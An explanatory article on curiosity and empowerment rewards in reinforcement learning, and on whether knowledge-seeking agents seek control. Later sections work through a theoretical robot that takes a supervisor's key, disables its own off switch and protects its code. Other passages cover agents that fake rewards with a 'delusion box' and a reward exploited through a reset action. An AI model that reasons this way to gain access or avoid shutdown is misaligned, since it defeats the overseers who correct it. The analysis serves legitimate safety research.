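# Rewarding an artificial agent for curiosity without rewarding it for control

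## What curiosity and control-seeking mean in an artificial agent

In machine learning, a curiosity reward is one that a system receives for learning about its surroundings rather than for completing a task. Control-seeking is acting to gain or keep the ability to change what happens later, for instance by getting into locked rooms, collecting supplies or staying switched on. The two are distinct but often occur together, because a system usually learns faster if it can move freely and nobody interrupts it. A system rewarded for learning may therefore pursue control as well, and the designer's problem is how to encourage curiosity without also encouraging control-seeking.

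### A robot in an unfamiliar flat

A household robot with wheels, a camera and one arm starts its first day in a flat. The robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. Its world model is its internal representation of how the flat behaves, which it uses to predict what it will see round the corner or what will happen if it pushes a chair. After each action the robot receives a number called a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

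The robot's horizon is how far into the future it counts reward when it chooses an action. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the standard form, in which the agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. With γ at 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. Designers can also cut the robot's life into episodes, bounded stretches after which the count starts afresh, such as one day between charges. An agent that counts only reward from the next step or the current episode is myopic. Spending an afternoon looking for the key to the study makes sense only for a robot whose horizon reaches to whatever lies behind the study door.

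An intrinsic reward comes from an agent's own experience or beliefs rather than from success at an assigned task, such as cleaning a floor. Aubret and colleagues compare a student who does mathematics homework out of interest with a classmate who does it for the grade. Intrinsic rewards are useful in practice because task rewards can be very rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must make a long series of exact moves before scoring, so an agent that moves at random almost never scores and has little reward to learn from. A curiosity reward, which is an intrinsic reward meant to make an agent learn about the world, gives it feedback before it scores.

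### Information gain

Such a reward needs a measure of learning. The cleanest one treats the agent's knowledge as a set of hypotheses with a probability on each. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the people in the flat. If they leave early, the kitchen is empty at eight on three mornings in four; if they leave late, it is empty on one morning in four. The robot starts with a prior probability of 1/2 on each hypothesis. At eight it finds the kitchen empty. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. The products are 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 for "early" and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 for "late", which rescale to 3/4 and 1/4. These new probabilities are the posterior. If the kitchen is empty on a second morning, the probability of "early" rises to 9/10.

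Information gain is the distance the robot can expect its beliefs to move, averaged over the things it might see:

IG = Σₒ p(o) Σₕ p(h | o) log₂ [ p(h | o) / p(h) ]

Here h runs over the hypotheses and o over the possible observations. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2. For an empty kitchen, this divergence is 3/4 × log₂(3/2) + 1/4 × log₂(1/2), or about 0.19 bits. An occupied kitchen gives the same value by symmetry, so one look is worth about 0.19 bits.

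The expected fall in the robot's uncertainty, or entropy, equals the expected divergence. Here, entropy falls from one bit to 0.81 after the look. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) derives the equality for any learner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule. The equality holds on average but can fail on a particular morning. If the robot sees an empty kitchen on Monday and an occupied one on Tuesday, it returns to even odds. Tuesday's look makes it less certain, even though its beliefs change and the divergence is positive.

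*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) treats information gain as the optimal curiosity reward for an agent with a Bayesian prior, and cites a 1956 paper by D. V. Lindley on the information an experiment provides. *VIME* (2016) used information gain to reward agents built on neural networks, and was the first to do so according to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a world model of substantial size, so working systems use approximations and substitutes, which differ in what they reward.

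### Empowerment

Control has a measure in the same unit. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, asked what sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account have in common, and answered that each gives its owner more options. They defined empowerment as the maximum mutual information between a sequence of actions and what the agent's sensor reads afterwards:

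E = max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

A is the action sequence, O is the later observation, and H is the entropy. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. One can think of empowerment as the most information the agent can send to its own future sensors through its actions.

When every action has a certain outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject. A robot that can enter eight rooms has three bits of empowerment, and locking four of the rooms reduces that to two. An agent with zero empowerment has no influence on anything it can perceive, a condition Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

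Now suppose the robot stands at a switch that it knows turns a lamp on in the up position and off in the down position. If it picks the two positions equally often, H(O) is one bit and H(O | A) is zero, so the switch gives it one bit of empowerment. The information gain is zero because the robot already assigns probability one to the hypothesis that the switch works, and flicking it can't change that. In the kitchen at eight, by contrast, each look gives an information gain of 0.19 bits, but the robot can't affect when people leave for work.

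Suppose the robot believes an untested switch is equally likely to be wired to the lamp or dead. Flicking it up reveals which, for an information gain of one bit. Flicking the switch is an intervention, an action that changes part of the world, whereas looking into the kitchen was only observation. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes two measures of an agent's control: objective empowerment, which uses the way the world really works, and subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about it. Before the flick, the robot's objective empowerment is one bit if the switch is wired and zero if it is dead. Its subjective empowerment is 0.32 bits, the maximum for a channel in which "up" lights the lamp half the time and "down" never does.

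| Situation | Information gain from one try or look | Empowerment by the robot's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Switch that it knows to work | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Switch with even odds of working | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |
| Switch that it knows to be dead | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Kitchen at eight, seen from the door | 0.19 bits | 0 bits |

After the test, the robot will estimate its control at either one bit or zero, with equal chance. It can therefore expect its estimate to rise from 0.32 bits to an average of 0.5, even though nothing in the flat has been rewired. Salge and colleagues give the general result that an agent that can tell which state the world is in has, on average, at least as much empowerment as one that cannot, so knowledge is a source of control whatever the agent is rewarded for.

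Curiosity and empowerment are linked, but they are not interchangeable. Elmoznino and colleagues write that exploring what one can control and improving a world model are "not equivalent in general". *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives the example of a responsive display that provides a full bit of empowerment but teaches the agent nothing. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) distinguish the two by time. Curiosity measures what the agent has been learning along its path, whereas empowerment measures the futures open to it from its current state.

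Under some conditions, curiosity and control-seeking even favour different choices. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse in a corridor of n + 1 rooms, numbered from 0 to n, each with a lever and a light. In room i, the lever determines the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin flip does. The mouse has full control of the light in room n, but it can't learn anything about the coin there. If the coin's bias drifts over the weeks, the best place to learn about the drift is room 0, where the lever has no effect. The paper proves that the influence of an agent's observations on its actions and the influence of its actions on its observations cannot both reach their maximum over the same interval. This gives only limited reassurance that a curious agent won't seek control, because the theorem concerns the influence of observations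 on behaviour, which is not quite the same as knowledge, and it allows an agent to gain control first and use it to learn later.

Empowerment also leaves out some of what people worry about, because it counts only effects that reach the agent's own sensors within a set number of steps. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neuron that a person can make fire without noticing, which adds nothing to that person's empowerment. Leverage is the broader term for an agent's ability to change later states of the world. It includes access, resources and freedom from interruption, whether or not the agent sees them.

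### Three routes from curiosity to control

The most direct way to make a curious agent seek control is to reward it for control. Researchers do this when they use empowerment, a measure of control, as an exploration reward. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents with no other reward. Their method teaches the agent a set of skills and estimates a state's empowerment from how well a classifier can tell, from the outcome, which skill the agent used. A second policy is rewarded for reaching states where that estimate is high. In a version of Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, the agents collected wood and saplings, made tools, built shelters, and learned to dodge or kill zombies. They unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

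Some of this follows from how the researchers measured empowerment in Crafter. They measured it over the agent's inventory, so the agent was rewarded for something close to stocking up. The choice of variables also mattered in a simulated arena. An ant-like robot walked to the middle of the floor and stayed there when the measure covered every variable, but went to a ball when the measure covered only the ball's position. A designer can avoid rewarding control in this way by leaving empowerment out of the reward.

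Control can also be a means to learning. The robot rewarded only for information gain will learn most of what it can from the kitchen within days, while the study stays locked. An agent has an instrumental control incentive when influencing something would increase its expected reward, and the robot has one if opening the study would do so. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) points out that goals as different as manufacturing paperclips and exploring galaxies share intermediate goals, most obviously obtaining energy. Learning about the world is another goal that shares them. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) interprets one term in a theoretical universal agent's objective as a form of empowerment, and argues that the agent seeks power partly because of that term and partly to secure later reward.

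Evidence for this route comes from *Active Inference*, which reports that an agent's empowerment rises as it explores, although its objective doesn't include empowerment. But this is subjective empowerment, which can rise simply because the agent's beliefs improve, as the untested switch shows. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent sought more control.

The remaining route is training, which strengthens whatever tends to accompany reward, including traits that are not themselves rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy setting with a small table-based policy and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used to train language models. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. A separate trait correlated with that quality but was not part of the reward function. The trait became more common when the correlation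 was positive and rarer when it was negative, closely following the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. A trait could not spread if none of the actions displayed it.

The trait in that experiment was abstract and had no connection to control. Still, if the robot usually learned most on days when it had pocketed a key or stayed out of reach of its off switch, the same process should strengthen those tendencies. They could then persist as habits after the designer removed the curiosity reward.

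### Innate drives in brain-like AI

The question matters especially to people who think that advanced AI may come to resemble the brain in its basic design. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, an essay by Steven Byrnes last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into two parts. More than 90 per cent of it by volume, including the cortex, is a learning subsystem that begins life producing useless output and improves through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a steering subsystem built by the genome, and it sends the learning subsystem its reward signals. Innate drives are the components of that reward. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high social status, so two broadly similar learning algorithms produce very different animals.

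A programmer building such a system would have to write the steering part, and could include drives that no animal has. Byrnes lists curiosity, with a question mark, among the few drives that general intelligence may require, at least early in training. A drive for autonomy is not on his list, so a designer might hope to include curiosity and leave out autonomy. But a designer who copied human curiosity might also copy a liking for control. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes infants as young as three months who alternate between kicking and lying still to find out what moves a mobile, and who smile and coo when their own actions cause an effect but not when it happens independently of them.

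Leaving out the drive for autonomy would also not necessarily prevent an agent from seeking control. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as wanting to get out of debt, which arise from those drives and everything the learner has picked up. A robot whose only drive is curiosity could still acquire the explicit goal of keeping the study key.

Any design that tries to keep curiosity but remove control-seeking should therefore be judged by which incentive it removes and what the agent can no longer learn or do. The crudest remedy is to shut the robot in the kitchen. This gives the robot little leverage but leaves its reward unchanged, and as it finds less to learn in the kitchen, opening the door becomes its best remaining source of information. The robot also cannot reach the switch in the hall to test whether it works the lamp.

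## What different curiosity rewards pay for

Designers have tried at least six quantities as rewards for exploration, and each favours a different kind of experience. Some increase when the agent learns something, others when it sees something rare or random, and one, empowerment, increases with the agent's control. A designer who wants curiosity without control-seeking therefore has to start by choosing which quantity to reward.

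### Counts, errors and progress

The simplest curiosity reward is based on visit counts. The reward for seeing observation o is 1/√(N(o) + 1), where N(o) is the number of times the agent has seen it before. The first sighting gives a reward of 1, the fourth 1/2 and the hundredth 1/10. Counting is impractical when observations are camera images, because almost every image is new.

A prediction-error reward uses the agent's world model instead of counts. The model predicts the next observation, and the reward grows with the difference between the prediction and what the agent observes. Some designers measure this difference as the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations. Others use surprise, −log₂ q(o), where q(o) is the probability the model assigned to the actual observation o. An observation with a predicted probability of 1/2 gives a reward of one bit, and one with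 a probability of 1/8 gives three bits.

Now suppose the flat has a television showing static, and the robot watches a single pixel that is black or white with equal chance. Its best forecast is always 1/2, so it gets one bit of surprise as a reward every time it looks, though there is nothing to learn. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward and then, to avoid the problem, proposed rewarding errors that shrink over time.

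In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried another remedy, measuring prediction error only on features the agent can affect. The agent would then ignore static on a television across the room. But Yuri Burda and colleagues showed in 2018 that the static attracts the agent again if it holds the remote control, because the noise then depends on its actions. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Hou, An and Du measured a similar effect in MountainCar, a simple driving task, by adding a control that replaced the true observation with random numbers. An agent with Pathak's reward covered 91 per cent of the possible states without the extra control and 13 per cent with it, the largest fall among the seven methods compared.

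Hou and colleagues' own reward measures learning progress:

r = E[ε_old] − ε_new

Here ε_new is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error on the latest observation. E[ε_old] is a second network's estimate of the error the previous version of the model would have made. For static, the two are equal on average, so the reward vanishes. The paper proves that, under a simplified model of sensor noise, this reward is at least proportional to information gain and is zero exactly when information gain is zero. It does not prove that the two measures rank every pair of experiences the same way.

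In MountainCar, the learning-progress agent's coverage fell only from 77 to 67 per cent when the researchers added the noisy control, though four of the six rival methods covered more ground without noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent made real progress within 20 million steps, while an established prediction-error method needed 50 million. The reward faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn in the areas it had reached, then jumped when it entered a new region.

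Information gain also gives no reward for static, because an observation that every hypothesis predicts equally well leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. In the master's thesis *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) put a tile of random noise beside the starting square of a small maze. Agents that maximised surprise stayed to watch it, while an agent that maximised information gain explored normally. In a maze without the noise tile, the information-gain agent visited 98.8 per cent of the reachable squares in 200 steps, compared with 72.7 per cent for the surprise agent.

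The result depended on the agent's hypotheses. When Aslanides used a model in which the only unknown was a dispenser's location, the information-gain agent covered just 77.2 per cent of the maze. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every move was worth zero and it wandered at random.

### An alarm that may never ring

In an example from Viteri and colleagues, several exploration rewards lead an agent to turn down information in favour of a responsive display. A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. "Inspect" reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off the machine's display. "Play" keeps the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The display shows a digit, which the agent sets with its buttons, and a colour, which depends on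 a fair coin. The agent knows this rule in advance, so it can learn nothing from the display. After startup, display steps alternate with alarm steps, and the agent can observe the alarm in either mode.

The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first alarm step, 1/8 that it rings at the second, and so on. Its uncertainty is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/16 × 4 + … = 2 bits

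Inspecting answers a yes-or-no question with even odds, so it gives the agent one bit of information. If the answer is no, the agent has nothing left to learn, but if it is yes, the agent still has two bits of uncertainty about when the alarm will ring. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1 bit.

A reward based on visit counts favours playing because the display makes the agent's readings more varied. With the display off, the agent gets the same reading at almost every step, and its total reward over 100 steps cannot exceed 22. If it plays and holds down the right button, it is sure of at least 24. Viteri and colleagues prove that playing earns more over every scoring period of 64 steps or more. Over an infinite period, every policy earns an infinite total, so the reward no longer favours either choice.

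The surprise reward favours playing because the coin's random colour yields one bit at every display step, while a blank display yields nothing. The alarm steps also favour playing. At the first of them, an agent that skipped inspection gets 0.81 bits of surprise on average, while an agent that inspected gets only 0.5, because half the time it already knows that the alarm will stay silent. The surprise reward therefore rewards the agent for remaining ignorant at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

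Empowerment favours playing because the buttons work. The agent's choice of digit gives it one bit of influence at each display step and none at each alarm step, averaging half a bit per step for as long as the machine runs. An agent that inspected receives no reward after startup. The calculation assumes that the agent fixes a sequence of button presses in advance and that only the last sensor reading counts. Under these assumptions, playing maximises both the long-run average reward and every discounted total.

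If the machine set the digit at random too, the agent would earn more surprise reward from playing than before, but no empowerment reward. Of the three rewards, only empowerment rewards the agent for the display's responsiveness itself.

Discounted information gain leads the agent to inspect, which gives it an answer but removes its only influence over what it sees. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for inspecting is 1.68 bits, made up of one bit immediately and a discounted 0.68 for what the agent learns later from the alarm. The reward for playing is 1.27 bits, because all the information comes later. Inspecting has the higher reward at every discount factor below 1 and over every finite scoring period.

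Without a discount, both choices yield the full two bits over an infinite run, so information gain no longer distinguishes them. A player who hears nothing for long enough becomes almost certain that the alarm will never ring. But no finite silence rules out a later alarm, so the player still doesn't know what the inspector learned at startup.

State entropy is another common exploration reward. It measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the states of the world:

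H(d), where d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s)

Viteri and colleagues tested the state entropy reward in a separate world with a starting state and two others. The action "test" takes the agent to one of the two others, depending on the value of an unknown bit, and so reveals the bit. The action "random" takes it to either with equal probability and reveals nothing. After either action, the agent stays where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, "test" earns 0.47 bits of state entropy whichever value the bit has, and "random" earns 1.37. The agent can therefore maximise this reward by letting chance decide where it goes.

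Splitting information into pieces can also distort a reward. Suppose an agent has four unknown bits, and one action reveals all four at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the complete answer and at most 3 for the partial one. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the complete answer earns 1.875 and the partial one earns up to 3. Information gain avoids this error because the gains from each step add up to the total reduction in uncertainty, however many steps there are.

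Viteri and colleagues also prove a more general result in favour of information gain. They count one policy as exploring better than another if the first policy's records are enough to simulate everything the second would have observed, but not the reverse. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive prior probability, the policy that explores better gets strictly more undiscounted information gain. The theorem doesn't cover the alarm machine, because its alarm could ring at infinitely many times.

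These results describe agents that maximise their reward perfectly, have a complete list of possible worlds and update their beliefs by exact Bayesian inference. They are not predictions of what a neural network would learn from an approximation. The paper also proposes a score that rewards every improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many worlds, but no algorithm can compute it in general. The alarm machine is designed to separate knowledge from control, so its buttons, unlike the study key, cannot help the agent learn.

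### Unknown laws and unpredictable surroundings

An agent can be uncertain about how the world works or about what state it is in now. Suppose a robot shares a flat with a cat that moves to one of four rooms at random every hour. The robot already knows this habit perfectly, so watching the cat gives it no new information about how the flat works. Each hour, though, it has two bits of uncertainty about where the cat is. Rewarding the robot for reducing that uncertainty gives it a reason to follow the cat from room to room, while rewarding it for making the cat's position predictable over the whole day gives it a reason to shut the cat in the kitchen.

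Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, trained agents to make their surroundings predictable in this way. The agent keeps a belief qₜ(z), a probability for each possible state z of its surroundings at time t. Averaging these beliefs over the episode so far gives a distribution q̄(z). If the cat roams, q̄ spreads over four rooms and has an entropy of two bits. If the cat stays in the kitchen and the robot knows it, the entropy approaches zero. The researchers' objective was to minimise this entropy, and their main training reward, called IC2, was

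r = E[log q̄(z) − log qₜ(z)]

with the expectation taken over the current belief. The reward is highest, at zero, when the current belief matches the average. Taken literally, the formula has a gap: a robot that never looks for the cat holds the same uniform belief all day, which also matches its average. The second term is there to encourage exploration, and in the experiments the agents did go looking.

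The researchers tested the method in three simulated environments, with images as the agent's only input. The first had an empty room and a room full of moving particles, which the agent could stop by tagging them. The second was an arena with approaching monsters that the agent could shoot. The third was a room with a bouncing box that the agent could freeze or trap. The researchers trained each agent three times without any task reward and ran it for 50 episodes after each training run.

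Agents with the IC2 reward found the particles and stopped them, froze the box, and turned steadily in the arena, shooting monsters. Agents with a reward for information gain about the current state found the moving objects but mostly watched them. In the arena they turned until a monster was close and then kept it in view, much as a surprise-seeking agent watches TV static. Agents that minimised surprise in the raw images tended to hide from moving objects, for instance by staying in the empty room.

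One combined reward encouraged the agent both to stabilize its surroundings and to gather information about them. The agent pinned the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box bounced back and forth in a tiny space. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the remaining movement kept supplying information.

Another agent, trained on an estimate of its empowerment, did not take control in any of the three environments. Rewarding an agent for control evidently doesn't guarantee that it will take control, at least when it has to estimate its control from images with a limited view. The IC2 agents took much more control, though they had no explicit reward for it.

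Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this kind of reward in the same place might learn to trap or disable one another, since a disabled robot is easier to predict. Without safeguards, a robot might do the same to living things, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. A designer who rewards an agent for reducing uncertainty should therefore specify uncertainty about the world's laws. In the same system, the researchers used a separate exploration policy only to collect data for the world model. Its reward approximated information gain about the model's parameters.

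### A reward found by search

Instead of choosing a formula, a designer can search for one that works. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this for agents in small grid mazes with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward had four "needs", satisfied by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or operating a door or box. A need h lies between 0 and 1 and starts each episode at 0.5. The reward for a step is the fall in

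V = Σ w h²

where w is the weight on each need. The search could also change how much an event relieved its need and how quickly the need returned.

After 1,560 training runs, the search algorithm selected a reward that gave positive weight to all four events. Only the need for new views returned during an episode, so the agent earned reward just once each for picking up an object, dropping one, and operating a door or box. It earned this reward for handling objects whether or not it learned anything from them. On a task that Metoyer had kept out of the search, the average success rate during training was 46 per cent with this reward, compared with 6 per cent with a novelty bonus and under 1 per cent with the task reward alone. A hand-designed reward tied to the key and door that mattered reached 77 per cent.

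Metoyer then retrained agents with an action that had been missing during the search, which carried no penalty and set every need to zero. Taking it at the start of an episode earned 0.64, the most that the searched reward could give in one episode. The agents had previously solved one task in all 20 training runs, but now solved it in 4. The average success rate fell from 83 per cent to 14, below the 29 per cent for agents trained on the task reward alone.

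Late in training, the agents pressed the reset button on about 8 per cent of steps, less than the 14 per cent expected from random choice, and their behaviour remained close to random. The reset removed much of their reason to explore because it gave them power over the quantity from which the program computed their reward, though no extra power over the maze. Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against failures present in its environments, and recommends including foreseeable exploits such as a reset.

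### Which rewards pay for leverage

Empowerment rewards leverage most directly. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how an agent can value a key by the empowerment it adds, without planning to use it for any particular goal. A robot with this reward would value the key to the study even if it had already seen everything inside. The reward also continues as long as the agent keeps its influence, while the alarm machine can never yield more than two bits of information.

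A reward for information gain doesn't depend on whether the information is useful to the agent. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) points out that two tests can have equal information gain even if only one affects what the agent can achieve. A robot would get the same reward for learning one bit about the cat's habits as for learning one bit about how the front door locks.

| Reward | What raises it | Relation to leverage |
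|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Observations the agent has seldom seen | No direct payment, but control can supply variety |
| Prediction error | Outcomes the model forecasts badly | No direct payment; random noise is enough |
| State entropy | Time spread over many states | No direct payment; chance movement is enough |
| Learning progress | A fall in the model's prediction error | No direct payment |
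| Information gain about laws | A change in beliefs about how the world works | No direct payment |
| Predictable surroundings (IC2) | States that stay the same | Pays for the effects of control |
| Metoyer's searched reward | New views and handling objects | Pays for some interventions |
| Empowerment | Influence over later observations | Pays for control itself |

Rewarding information gain or learning progress removes the direct reward for control and need not make exploration worse. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) reports that information gain led to more thorough exploration than a count-based novelty reward, both in simple agents and in agents with learned world models. The main drawback is computation. Hou and colleagues measure learning progress instead because, they note, methods for estimating information gain require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images. Under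 either reward, though, the study key can still be valuable as a means of learning.

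## Why an agent paid only for knowledge can still seek control

Theorists have defined an ideal agent whose only reward is information gain. No computer could run it exactly, but anyone can use the definition to calculate what it would do in a simple world, including whether it would take someone else's key.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

AIXI is a theoretical agent that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and acts to maximise reward. It depends on a teacher to supply that reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that needs no teacher, because its only goal is to explore its world completely. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) adapts the idea to worlds with randomness by rewarding information gain.

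Before it acts, the agent gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h). Following a policy π then produces a record x, which is everything the agent observes in its lifetime. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, restate the value of a policy. At the start of the agent's life it comes to

V(π) = Σₕ p(h) Σₓ p(x | h, π) log₂ [ p(x | h, π) / p(x | π) ]

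where p(x | π) is the probability of the record averaged over all the hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals p(h | x) / p(h), the posterior divided by the prior. The formula is therefore the information gain from the kitchen example, applied to a whole lifetime instead of one look.

This value can't exceed the entropy of the prior. A posterior can't be greater than 1, so the logarithm can't be greater than log₂ [1 / p(h)], and averaging that limit over the hypotheses gives the entropy. However long the agent lives, it can't expect to gain more than the uncertainty it started with, so 32 equally likely hypotheses can yield at most five bits. But the limit is infinite for Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. Leike and Hutter use this prior but give the agent a finite lifetime. They prove that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal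 policy by making successive guesses that eventually settle, though nobody can tell in general when they have settled.

Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. They also show that it ignores noise, as the information-gain agent in Aslanides's maze did.

A third result is that the agent avoids inescapable traps. Suppose the robot could roll off the balcony and break. Its observations would then be blank under every hypothesis, so it could earn no more reward. If it still had three bits to learn in the flat, it would lose those three bits of reward by going over the edge. A switch that turns the robot off for good has the same effect, so an agent that avoids traps is already preserving its options, but only in order to learn. Once it has nothing left to learn, it loses no reward by falling. If the fall would answer one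 last question, the best plan is to learn everything else first and then fall.

The agent can avoid only the traps it has reason to suspect. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines the dangers of exploring more thoroughly than this agent does.

### The supervisor's key

Suppose a robot has five steps to use in a records office. There are five yes-or-no facts it doesn't know, each with even odds, so it starts with 32 equally likely hypotheses and five bits of uncertainty. It can see one fact through a window, which gives it one bit on the first look and nothing after that. The other four facts are in a locked archive, where reading each one gives one bit. The supervisor has the only key. The robot can take it, but doing so uses one step and teaches the robot nothing.

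| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the key | Look: 1 | Wait: 0 | Wait: 0 | Wait: 0 | Wait: 0 | 1 bit |
| Take the key first | Key: 0 | Read: 1 | Read: 1 | Read: 1 | Read: 1 | 4 bits |
| Look first | Look: 1 | Key: 0 | Read: 1 | Read: 1 | Read: 1 | 4 bits |

Learning all five facts would take six steps, so the robot can get at most four bits. Six plans achieve this, and all of them include taking the key. Without the key, the best total is one bit. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive worth three bits, although it is not directly rewarded for keys, access or authority. An agent that counted only the reward from its next step would look through the window instead.

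The same arithmetic applies to interruption. Suppose the supervisor will switch the robot off after its second step unless the robot uses a step to disable the switch. If it leaves the switch alone, it can learn only one bit. If it disables the switch and takes the key, it can learn three bits in the three remaining steps. The best plan now uses two of the five steps to gain control.

Trap avoidance doesn't reliably deter the robot from taking the key. Suppose taking it carries a known probability q of permanent shutdown. The robot does best to look through the window first, because a shutdown can't take away what it has already learned. It then expects a total of 1 + 3(1 − q) bits if it goes for the key, and one bit if it doesn't. Even with a 90 per cent chance of shutdown, going for the key yields an expected 1.3 bits, so the robot takes the risk. Everything it still has to learn is behind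 the locked door, so it gains nothing more by staying safe outside.

The robot's choice changes if the supervisor is helpful. Suppose the robot can ask the supervisor to read out a fact from the archive, and each request takes one step. One look and four requests then give it all five bits, while taking the key would use up a step and leave it with four. If the supervisor answers each request only with probability a, asking yields an expected total of 1 + 4a bits, which is less than the four from taking the key when a is below 3/4. So the robot leaves the key alone if the supervisor is reliable and takes it if the supervisor often fails to answer. The reward is the same in every version, and the versions differ only in whether control is the quickest way to get the information.

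### A box for faking inputs

Some agents could earn their reward without learning anything about the world or doing anything useful in it. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by giving four theoretical agents a "delusion box". The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another.

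A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box works, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box works but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and ignoring it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

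A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a target, so it fakes them if that is quicker than reaching the goal. A prediction-seeking agent earns reward for correct forecasts, so it cuts itself off from the world by programming a sequence of observations that it can easily forecast.

This comparison uses the earlier knowledge-seeking agent, from before the change to information gain. Its environments are deterministic programs, and it tries to rule out as many of them as possible by a fixed future time. If the agent writes the box's output, that output can't help it distinguish between worlds that contain such a box, and relying on the box would block observations that could help. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best knowledge-seeker would not use the box consistently. The same reasoning should hold for the later agent, since every hypothesis predicts a fake observation that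 the agent has programmed.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. For comparison, they introduced a survival agent, which earns reward only while its original code is unchanged.

| Agent | What it does with the box | What it does when its code is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Shows itself the maximum reward | In a simple case, behaves exactly like the survival agent |
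| Goal-seeking | Fakes success if that is quicker | May find a safe state and then use the box, or pursue the goal in the world |
| Prediction-seeking | Makes its inputs easy to forecast | Must protect its code, but the box hides threats from it |
| Knowledge-seeking | Doesn't rely on it | Protects its code so that it can go on learning |

In the simple case, a reinforcement learner whose code is changed always takes the same action and receives no reward. With its code intact, it can use the box to give itself full reward forever. Its reward therefore depends entirely on keeping its code intact, which is also the survival agent's goal. The knowledge-seeker needs intact code too, but it also needs new things to observe, since it learns nothing by merely surviving. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of modification to make the knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous" without turning it into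 a survival agent.

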